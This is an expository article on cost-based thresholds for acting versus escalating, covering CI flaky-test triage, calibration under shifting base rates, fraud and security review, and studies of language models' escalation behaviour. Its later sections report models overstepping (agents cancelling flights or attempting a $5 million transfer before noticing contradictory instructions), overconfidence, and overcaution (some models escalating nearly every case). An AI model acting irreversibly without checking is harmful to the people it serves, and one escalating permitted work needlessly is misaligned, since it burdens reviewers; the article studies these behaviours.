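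The same reasoning works for triage, provided the comparison includes every cost. Unlike a constant policy, a classifier needs telemetry and someone to maintain it.

### SCOUT against the constant policies

Zhu and colleagues compare their calibrated rule with the uncalibrated scores but don't report results for always rerunning or always escalating. If the 736 test failures comprise 81 flaky and 655 persistent ones, as inferred earlier, always rerunning totals 765.4 units, the same as the uncalibrated rule, and always escalating totals 648.

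A second published figure supports the inference. With the automation overhead doubled, always rerunning would cost 875.8 units, and the uncalibrated rule cost 874.5. The 1.3-unit difference is exactly what the rule would save by escalating one persistent failure.

The next table extends the comparison to the paper's test of different costs. The values for the two constant policies are inferred, and those in the other columns are published.

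| Costs | τ\* | Always rerun | Always escalate | Uncalibrated | Sigmoid | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.128 | 765.4 | 648.0 | 765.4 | 538.4 | 496.9 |
| c_fn halved | 0.230 | 765.4 | 324.0 | 698.4 | 324.0 | 305.9 |
| c_fn doubled | 0.068 | 765.4 | 1,296.0 | 765.4 | 770.9 | 757.1 |
| c_auto doubled | 0.144 | 875.8 | 648.0 | 874.5 | 533.5 | 537.1 |

At the original costs, isotonic regression saves 35% compared with the uncalibrated scores but 23% compared with always escalating. The 35% saving includes 117 units that the team could have saved without the classifier by escalating everything.

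The published total doesn't determine how many failures the isotonic rule reran. It is consistent with rerunning 38 flaky and 128 persistent failures, for example. The saving of 151 units over always escalating would then have a standard error of about 50 and an interval from 53 to 249. Other combinations consistent with the total change the interval's width, but all of them keep it above zero. The classifier therefore probably helps in this simulation, but 736 failures are too few to estimate the saving precisely.

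A team might not have known in advance whether always rerunning or always escalating would cost less. Of the 2,944 earlier failures, 381 (12.9%) were flaky, so always rerunning would have cost 0.015 units less per failure. In the test period, 11.0% were flaky, and always escalating clearly cost less. Comparing the rule with both policies avoids crediting it for beating only the worse one.

The advantage nearly disappears in two of the other rows. With c_fn halved, isotonic regression costs 56% less than the uncalibrated scores but only 6% less than always escalating. Sigmoid scaling costs exactly the same as always escalating, presumably because none of its scores reached 0.230. With c_fn doubled, isotonic regression costs 8.3 units less than always rerunning, which is about half the new cost of one needless escalation. Sigmoid scaling costs slightly more than always rerunning.

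Zhu and colleagues present these rows as evidence that calibration still helps when the cost estimates are wrong. But they recalculated the threshold for each row, so the rows describe teams that know their costs. A team with a wrong estimate would keep using 0.128. If its rule reran the 38 flaky and 128 persistent failures, and a needless escalation really cost 4 units, the total would be 324.9, about the same as always escalating. If it really cost 16, the total would be 840.9, or 75 more than always rerunning. For this team, a twofold error in either direction would eliminate the benefit of the classifier.

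The GitHub Actions results probably need the same adjustment. Isotonic regression and a tree-based calibrator had the same cost (608.05), weighted cost and hours saved, so they almost certainly took the same actions. Sigmoid scaling's cost was 1.15 lower, which is the cost of rerunning one persistent failure. The simplest explanation is that the first two reran every failure and sigmoid scaling reran all but one. If so, beta calibration's cost of 589.45 is 19% below that of the uncalibrated scores but only 3% below that of always rerunning.

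### Where a classifier has most to offer

A classifier can save no more than the avoidable cost of the better constant policy, which is either always escalating or always rerunning. Per failure, the avoidable cost of always escalating is 7.85 times the share of failures that are flaky, and that of always rerunning is 1.15 times the share that are persistent.

| Flaky share | Avoidable cost of always escalating | Avoidable cost of always rerunning |
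|---|---|---|
| 2% (invented) | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| 12.6% (SCOUT's benchmark) | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 25% (TELUS) | 1.96 | 0.86 |
| 68% (Ge and Zhang's rerun builds) | 5.34 | 0.37 |

The smaller figure in each row is the limit. It is highest when the flaky share equals τ\*, where the two figures are equal. Far from that point, one of the constant policies already avoids most of the possible error cost.

Weather forecasters measure a forecast by the fraction of this possible saving that it achieves. Richardson shows in *Predictability and economic value* that a yes-or-no forecast achieves the largest fraction for users whose threshold equals the base rate. That fraction is the share of events correctly forecast minus the share of non-events wrongly forecast as events. In one example, a five-day rain forecast gave some users up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but users with thresholds below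 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. Probability forecasts helped a wider range of users because each could apply their own threshold.

By this measure, SCOUT's isotonic rule achieved 24% of the possible saving, because perfect triage would have cost about 12 units (81 × 0.15). *Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial on the measure from the scores package, gives a similar figure for road gritting in Britain. Gritting cost £20,000 a night and an untreated frost cost £160,000, which gives a threshold of 0.125. Over 77 nights, using forecasts instead of always gritting cut the total cost from £1.54 million to £1.34 million. That saving was 23% of what perfect forecasts would have saved.

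Better algorithms can't remove the limit. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte calculate what the best possible classifier would save on data with bell-shaped distributions. In their example, it removes 80% of the cost of the better constant policy when the two kinds of error have equal total stakes, about half when the stakes are 10 to 1, and a quarter at 50 to 1. SCOUT's benchmark has almost equal stakes (0.99 to 1.01), so it shows a classifier near its best. Among Ge and Zhang's builds, the ratio would be over 14 to 1.

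A weak classifier is useful over a much narrower range of flaky shares. A rule that reruns 38 of 81 flaky failures and 128 of 655 persistent ones does better than always escalating or always rerunning only while the flaky share is between about 6% and 18%. Below that range, always escalating is better, and above it, always rerunning is. Correcting the scores when the share changes would widen the range.

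### When the flaky share changes

A calibrated score is correct for the mix of failures in the calibration data. If the team repairs its worst flaky tests, the share of flaky failures falls and the old scores become too high. For a score p, Elkan's odds correction from earlier becomes the following when the share changes from b to b′:

p′ = b′·(p − p·b) / (b − p·b + b′·p − b·b′).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes an equivalent calculation that is easier to do by hand. It multiplies each class's probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

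Take failure B from the first section, with a score of 0.20, and suppose the flaky share has fallen from 12.6% to 5%:

- Flaky: 0.20 × 0.05/0.126 = 0.079
- Persistent: 0.80 × 0.95/0.874 = 0.870
- Corrected probability: 0.079 / (0.079 + 0.870) = 0.084

The system should now escalate failure B. Rerunning failures like it would waste 9 × (0.128 − 0.084), or about 0.40 units each. The team can get the same decisions by keeping the uncorrected scores and raising the cutoff to 0.286, the old score that corresponds to a corrected score of 0.128.

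The correction requires the new share, which the system can't observe because it doesn't rerun the failures it escalates. The team can estimate it from the small random sample of escalated failures described in the previous section. Suppose that in one month the system reruns 200 of 1,000 failures and 30 pass. It also reruns a random 5% of the other 800, and one of those 40 passes. That pass represents 20 failures, so the estimated share is (30 + 20)/1,000, or 5%. The estimate would have been 3% with no passes in the sample and 9% with three, so the team should combine several months of data before relying on it.

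The correction also assumes that only the proportions of flaky and persistent failures have changed. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable for many medical conditions, where the disease produces the symptoms and only its frequency varies between populations. The assumption is less secure in CI, because repairing the tests that fail under lock contention reduces the number of flaky failures, and those that remain are of a different kind, with different telemetry. The formula can't correct for that difference, so the team needs newly labelled failures.

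If a team can estimate a range for the flaky share, it knows in advance which scores have to be accurate. For example, if the share could be between 5% and 25%, the right cutoff on the old scores could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.29. Flores and colleagues argue that calibration within such a range of scores is enough, and that errors outside it don't harm the decision.

### New workloads and database versions

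Zhu and colleagues also tested larger changes in their simulation. They calibrated State LR on some workloads and applied it to others, then did the same across database versions, keeping the threshold at 0.128 throughout.

| Calibration | New workloads | Version 7 to 8 | Version 8 to 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,224.5 | 1,244.9 | 1,290.5 |
| Sigmoid scaling | 869.5 | 1,153.9 | 930.6 |
| Beta calibration | 839.3 | 995.9 | 930.5 |
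| Isotonic regression | 870.5 | 875.5 | 998.8 |
| Venn–Abers | 867.4 | 867.9 | 1,012.8 |
| OA-Cal | 839.3 | 875.5 | 930.5 |

The costs in different columns aren't comparable, because the test sets differ. The paper doesn't give each set's size or flaky share, so the costs of the constant policies are uncertain here, and the assumed values matter. Suppose the uncalibrated rule again reran everything in the move from version 7 to 8. If 12.6% of those failures were flaky, always escalating would have cost about 1,220 units, slightly more than sigmoid scaling's 1,154. If 11.0% were flaky, it would have cost about 1,054, and sigmoid scaling would have been worse than using no classifier.

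OA-Cal (overlap-aware calibration) is SCOUT's procedure for choosing a calibration method when the new setting has no labels yet. It trains a small classifier to tell the raw scores of the old labelled failures from those of the new unlabelled ones. If the two sets of scores overlap reasonably well, OA-Cal gives more weight to the old failures whose scores are common in the new setting. It then picks a method by its decision cost on the old data, as described earlier.

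If the two sets are easy to tell apart, OA-Cal turns the weighting off, because a few old failures would get most of the weight. For example, if 10 of 100 failures have a weight of 9.1 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size, usually computed as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 12. When overlap is poor or there are few calibration failures, OA-Cal also excludes methods that can overfit the old data, such as isotonic regression.

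Both precautions helped with the new workloads. Allowing isotonic regression raised the cost from 839.3 to 870.5, and forcing the weights on raised it to 1,004.5. The tree-based calibrator also had a cost of 1,004.5 on the same data, so the weights probably led the procedure to select that method. In the move from version 8 to 7.5, where the calibration set had only 246 failures, neither change made a difference.

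OA-Cal never beat the best individual method, and in the move from version 7 to 8 its cost was 7.6 units higher than that of Venn–Abers. Its benefit was avoiding a bad choice of method. Its total cost over the three transfers was 2,645 units, about 4% lower than that of using isotonic regression every time.

No method was best everywhere because they fail in different ways. Isotonic regression follows the old data closely, including quirks that don't recur in the new setting, and at the benchmark's base rate 246 failures would include only about 31 flaky ones. Sigmoid scaling is steadier but can't fit a relationship with a different shape, which may be why it did so badly in the move from version 7 to 8. Every method also learns what a raw score meant in the old setting. If the same score corresponds to a different flaky share in the new one, detecting the change requires reruns there, because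 unlabelled scores can't reveal it however well the two sets overlap.

Evidence from outside CI gives even less support for using one calibration method everywhere. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. In 832 of them, which used standard two-class models on tabular data, the best methods beat a randomly chosen competitor about 60% of the time, and uncalibrated scores did so about half the time. Smooth methods such as beta calibration generally did better than those that sort scores into steps, including ordinary isotonic regression. *CalArena* ranked the methods by Brier score, so its ranking may not hold for costs at one threshold. SCOUT's raw scores were also unusually poor, which left more for calibration to correct. But a team should include "no calibration" among its candidates, in case its own model doesn't need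 any.

### What to monitor

Four measures cover most of what can go wrong once the rule is in use.

| Measure | Warning sign | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun rate | A sudden jump or drop | Missing telemetry, a changed input, or a widespread fault |
| Pass rate of reruns | A fall towards τ\* | Fewer failures are flaky, or the scores have become too high |
| Flaky share among scores near τ\* | Persistently above or below τ\* | The calibration is out of date |
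| Cost per failure, compared with both constant policies | A shrinking advantage | The classifier no longer separates the failures well enough, or the flaky share has moved away from τ\* |

The rerun rate responds quickly to technical faults because it needs no labels. SCOUT replaces missing measurements with zero, and it can be set to escalate when too many important ones are missing. With that setting, a network fault that also cuts off the telemetry would send every failure to a person, even though many of them are flaky. The team should count these automatic escalations separately.

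The rerun rate is a poor guide to the share of failures that are flaky. The rule reruns 38 of 81 flaky failures and 128 of 655 persistent ones. If the flaky share fell from 11% to 5%, the rule's rerun rate would only fall from 23% to 21%. The share of reruns that pass would fall from 23% to 11%, which is much easier to notice.

The pass rate also shows whether the reruns are worthwhile overall. Compared with always escalating, the rule saves 7.85 units for each rerun that passes and loses 1.15 for each that fails, so more than 12.8% of reruns must pass for the rule to come out ahead. In the month with 200 reruns, 30 passed (15%), and the rule saved 30 × 7.85 − 170 × 1.15 = 40 units. The team can calculate this without labels for the escalated failures, since escalating them costs the same under both policies. With only 200 reruns, however, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 10%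 to 20%, a range that includes the 12.8% break-even rate.

A good overall pass rate can hide wasteful reruns just above the threshold. If half the reruns score around 0.50 and pass half the time, the rest could score just above the threshold and pass only 5% of the time, and the overall rate would still be 27.5%. The team should therefore check the pass rate separately for scores near the threshold, such as 0.10 to 0.16. Normal reruns provide the data for the upper part of that band, and the random sample provides it for the lower part.

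Cost per failure can rise because more failures are flaky, so a rise alone doesn't show that the rule is working worse. The team should therefore compare the rule's cost with what always rerunning and always escalating would have cost in the same month. The comparison with always rerunning needs the random sample, because it depends on how many escalated failures would have passed on a rerun.

### Recalibrate, reprice or drop

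The team should recalibrate when the flaky share of failures scored near τ\* stays on the wrong side of τ\* for longer than chance would explain. It should also recalibrate after any change that could alter the meaning of a score, such as a new database version, a new set of machines or a retrained model. If only the proportions of flaky and real failures have changed, Elkan's correction is faster and needs less data than fitting a new curve. If tests with high scores pass on rerun no more often than those with low scores, recalibration won't help and the model needs retraining.

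When the costs change, the team should recompute τ\*. A tool that halves investigation time or a stricter release schedule changes τ\* but not the probabilities. A different rerun budget changes both. With a larger budget, a persistent failure uses more attempts, and some failures once labeled persistent become flaky, so the team has to recalibrate with labels that match the new budget. After recomputing τ\*, the team should check the scores around the new threshold, since it may have been watching only those around the old one. It should also repeat the comparison with the constant policies, because SCOUT's saving fell from 23% to 6% or less when c_fn halved or doubled.

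The team should drop the classifier if, even after recalibration, it fails to beat the better constant policy over several test periods and across the plausible range of costs. The team should also drop a classifier that saves less than it costs to run. If 8 units are worth the $5.67 that an investigation cost at CQSE, SCOUT's saving of 151 units comes to about $107 for 736 failures, which is less than the $150 assumed there for an hour of a developer's time. At TELUS's much higher estimates, or with many thousands of failures a month, the same percentage saving could easily justify the work.

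Drummond and Holte suggest trying a different prediction target before giving up. They cite a fraud detector that judged whole days of phone use instead of single calls, which made the two classes closer in size. A triage team could make one decision per incident, so that ten jobs that failed because of the same network fault count as one case.

If the team falls back on always rerunning, it will keep collecting a label for every failure and can easily test a new classifier later. If it falls back on always escalating, it should still rerun a small random sample of failures. Otherwise it will stop collecting labels and won't know when the flaky share has risen enough to make reruns worthwhile again.

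## When escalation means asking a person

In the triage rule, escalating a persistent failure adds no work, because a developer has to diagnose a real fault anyway. In many other automated systems, escalation does add work. When a moderation system passes a comment to a person, for example, that person spends the same time on it whether or not the system's own answer was right. The system should therefore escalate only when the chance that its answer is wrong is high enough to justify the person's time.

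### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, c_l the cost of a review (l for labour), and c_w the cost of acting on a wrong answer. For now, assume the reviewer is always right.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 0 | c_w |
| **Escalate** | c_l | c_l |

Elkan's general formula uses the extra cost of the wrong action in each column. Acting on a wrong answer costs c_w − c_l more than escalating it, and escalating a right answer costs c_l more than acting on it. The threshold is therefore

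(c_w − c_l) / ((c_w − c_l) + c_l) = 1 − c_l/c_w,

and the rule is:

**act if p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w, otherwise escalate.**

If a wrong action costs as much as four reviews, the system should act when it is at least 75% likely to be right. At 80%, acting costs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 reviews on average, less than the one review that escalating costs. At 70%, acting costs 1.2 reviews on average, so the system should escalate.

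Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Chow's rule gives a classifier a reject option, so it can decline a case when its best answer isn't likely enough to be right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives a version for systems that are also rewarded for right answers. The threshold is (A − W) / (R − W), where A, W and R are the scores for abstaining, a wrong answer and a right answer. In a quiz that scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, the threshold is 0.5.

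### Automatic yes, automatic no, or review

The basic rule charges the same for every wrong answer. Suppose instead that a bank's system checks payments for fraud. Blocking a legitimate payment costs 1 unit, letting a fraudulent one through costs 8, and having a person check costs 0.3. If f is the probability of fraud, the expected costs are:

- Block automatically: (1 − f) × 1
- Allow automatically: f × 8
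- Review: 0.3

Blocking costs no more than a review when 1 − f ≤ 0.3, which means f is at least 0.70. Allowing costs no more than a review when 8f ≤ 0.3, which means f is at most 0.0375. Between those cutoffs, a review costs least.

| Probability of fraud | Block | Allow | Review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.30 | allow |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | review |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 3.20 | 0.30 | review |
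| 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.40 | 0.30 | block |

Each cutoff is Chow's rule applied to one of the two answers. The answer "fraud" must be at least 1 − 0.3/1 = 70% likely to be right, and the answer "not fraud" at least 1 − 0.3/8 = 96.25%. A single confidence threshold would be wrong for at least one answer. With a 90% threshold, for example, the system would allow a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, at an average cost of 0.80 instead of 0.30.

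The review band narrows as the review cost, r, rises. It exists only if the lower cutoff, r/8, is below the upper one, 1 − r, which requires r to be less than 8/9, or about 0.89. When r equals 8/9, both cutoffs equal 1/9, the probability at which blocking and allowing have the same expected cost. If r is higher, the system should use 1/9 as an ordinary threshold and never ask anyone. For any two error costs, the limit on r is their product divided by their sum. When both errors cost c_w, the limit is c_w/2, because one of the two answers is always at least 50% likely to be right.

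This limit is a useful check on published figures. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* reports that reviews were worth up to 4.35 units each when a missed case cost 50 and a false alarm cost 1. But flagging every case automatically would cost at most 1 unit per case, so no review is worth 4.35. The figure suggests that the paper compared review with a poor automatic rule.

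### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

If the reviewer is right with probability q, an escalated case costs c_l for the review plus an average of (1 − q)·c_w for the reviewer's errors, and the rule becomes "act if p ≥ q − c_l/c_w". *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger one. If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75% when reviewers are always right and 70% when they are right 95% of the time. If they are right only 75% of the time, it drops to 50%, and reviewing a yes-or-no question is never worthwhile because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

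In the payment example, reviewers' errors mostly lower the upper cutoff:

| Reviewers' error rate | Review if the probability of fraud is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0375 and 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.046 and 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.055 and 0.35 |
| 33% or more | never |

The upper cutoff moves further because a reviewer who clears a fraudulent payment causes 8 units of harm, which is most likely to happen when fraud is likely. The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes equally often on every case. But payments that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for people, so a bank should measure its reviewers' error rate on cases from the review band.

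Using a fixed review cost, r, also assumes that a reviewer is available. If cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the queue keeps growing. Raising r until the number of reviews fits the time available prevents this. At r = 0.6, the review band in the payment example (with accurate reviewers) shrinks to between 0.075 and 0.40, which removes the cases where a review saves least. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar adjustment at OpenTable, where customer-service agents follow escalation rules whose thresholds can change when staff are short.

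Wang, Liu and Wang study several AI agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. Their model assigns separate costs to interrupting the person, getting the answer and each period a task stays unfinished. They prove that no ranking based on a separate score for each agent is always optimal, because answering one question delays all the others. An agent with other work may benefit from asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask.

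### The thresholds language models use by default

A language model agent makes this choice whenever it acts instead of asking for guidance, even if nobody has given it a threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the thresholds that eight models use in practice, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

The models answered yes-or-no questions based on records of real human decisions. They predicted whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking (119,390 bookings), whether a lender approved a loan (20,000 applications), whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic (159,686 comments), and which of two films a viewer would rate higher (pairs drawn from a million ratings). A fifth dataset, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used only as a side check, covered whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models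 tested on it escalated 68% to 98% of the dilemmas.

In each test, the model first read a case along with an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan, and made a prediction. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran 250 cases per condition and plotted how often each model escalated against how accurate its predictions were. They fitted a straight line to the points and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

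The last column of the table shows how many times as costly as a review a wrong action would have to be for that threshold to be right under Chow's rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a wrong action, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
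| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right, which no cost ratio justifies. The other thresholds aren't mistakes in themselves, because the prompts in this part of the study didn't state any costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a system that escalates as if errors were about a fifth as costly, and the company couldn't have predicted the change from the models' size or design. The thresholds are approximate, since some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

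### Overconfidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy signal, so that each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They looked up each model's new escalation rate on its earlier line and took the matching accuracy as its self-estimate. If a model escalated as often without the signal as it had with a 90% signal, its self-estimate was 90%.

Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one comment condition.

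The method infers a model's confidence from its behaviour and assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its own accuracy. A model that escalated more often just because the prompt contained less information would look underconfident, so the count of 201 is less certain than it seems.

Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If a wrong action costs as much as four reviews and a model overestimates its accuracy by 20 points, it will act when it is as little as 55% likely to be right. Acting then costs an average of 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 reviews, while asking costs one.

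### Stating the costs and training on them

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They tested each model with and without this statement, and with less or more reasoning before the answer. The table shows how often each model chose the action with the lower expected cost.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
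|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it also reasoned before answering. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because its lowest setting still includes some reasoning. The rows without stated costs are a baseline, not a fair test, because the models were graded against a cost ratio they weren't given.

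Next, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1, the cost of escalating. The training covered three of the four main datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The fine-tuned model then chose the right action 100% of the time on every dataset, including the film ratings it had not trained on, except that it scored 98.3% on hotel bookings when the prompt gave the costs in dollars.

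When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The near-perfect score is therefore evidence that the model could apply Chow's rule to a probability it was given, but not that it could estimate its own chance of being wrong.

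Even 84% overstates how well the model did. A model that wrote "80%" for every case, without considering any of them, would act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8 and above. Those actions are often right, because at a ratio of 50 the system should escalate anything less than 98% certain. At a ratio of 4, where the right action depends more on the true accuracy, the fine-tuned model scored only 48% to 68%. A team still has to get the probability from another source, such as a calibrated classifier or a record of past results, and can then apply the threshold with one line of code.

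### Tests on other and newer models

Other tests also found that language models are poor at turning their own uncertainty into a decision. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On a set of very hard questions, the models kept answering almost everything, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

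The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten scores. Gemini 3 Flash's score, for example, rose from −0.517 to −0.169 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score remained below zero, the score for never answering. The stated confidence was far too high (89% on average for Gemini 3 Flash), so even the right threshold let through too many wrong answers.

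Moon tested smaller open models and found that the prompt's wording affected abstention much more than the stated threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Frequent requests for help may therefore reflect the prompt's wording rather than the costs of errors.

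As an alternative, Moon recalibrated each model's estimated probability that its answer was correct and compared it with the threshold outside the model. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method depended on suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the rule scored worse at the 75% threshold than never answering.

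More capable models respond to a stated threshold, but not well enough. Moon describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than a model that never answered would have.

Agents that use tools can also act before working out whether they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tasks where an agent should hold back. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. A threshold can't prevent this unless the software around the model applies it before every action that is hard to undo. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the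 end of 2026, so a team using one of those should run its own test.

### Security alerts

Security analysts have to decide which of many alerts to investigate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) sets the cost of closing an alert about a real attack at 10 and the cost of investigating a false alarm at 1. As in SCOUT's table, escalating a real problem costs nothing extra, so the system should escalate an alert if the probability of an attack is at least 1/11, or about 0.0909. If every investigation cost 1, including those of real attacks, the threshold would be 0.10.

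One study used a public benchmark of network traffic to compare this threshold, applied to calibrated scores, with the usual cutoff of 0.5 on raw scores.

| Model and threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
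| Random forest, 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The total cost fell by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest. Part of this reduction would have been possible without a classifier. Escalating every alert would have cost 1 unit per harmless alert, so its total cost would have been lower than that of logistic regression unless the data contained more than 43,256 harmless alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir also added a safety rule that escalates alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, but the rule had no effect because those probabilities were already far above the threshold.

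The rule assumes that reviewers have time for every alert it sends them, which may not hold at the volumes in this study. With logistic regression, the lower threshold escalated 28,844 more alerts, of which 21,407 were attacks and 7,437 were false alarms. If each alert took five minutes to review, a figure invented for illustration, that would be about 2,400 hours of extra work. The analysts in the study were simulated and caught every attack the system escalated. Real analysts with that many alerts would probably miss some attacks, and a false alarm might do more harm when it follows many others.

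### Donor kidneys

The kidney study discussed earlier, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, sets a threshold of 2/3 for keeping a kidney in the standard sequence. Wrongly keeping it there has a cost of 1, and wrongly taking it out has a cost of 0.5. Two simple models each give a 99% confidence interval for the probability that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval is on one side of 2/3. The system defers the kidney for review if neither model recommends an action or if they recommend different ones.

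It decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred 6.5%. A more complex model, XGBoost, reviewed the deferred cases in place of a person. The study also ran XGBoost on all the other kidneys for comparison.

| | Share of kidneys | Average cost, simple models | Average cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both simple models recommend the same action | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the decision tree recommends one | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
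| Only the rule set recommends one | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | none | 0.202 |

Error costs were highest when only one of the simple models made a recommendation, but the system didn't defer any of those decisions. XGBoost would have done better on those kidneys, so a second opinion would have been useful there too.

The deferral rule also leaves out the cost of a review. For one group of deferred kidneys, the decision tree's interval ran from 0.486 to 0.710. Even if the true probability were 0.710, removing such a kidney from the sequence would cost only 1.5 × (0.710 − 0.667), or 0.065 units, more than keeping it in. If the interval was right, a review that cost more than that wouldn't be worthwhile.

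The weakest assumption here is that the costs and labels are correct. The 0.5 represents how much fairness to patients on the waiting list matters compared with saving a kidney, which nobody can measure the way they can measure an analyst's time. The labels record whether patients and their doctors accepted a kidney in the past, and those decisions may reflect outdated caution. When an AI agent compared 113 of the system's rules with medical research, it suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for 8. Six of those 8 concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better after transplant than past refusals imply.
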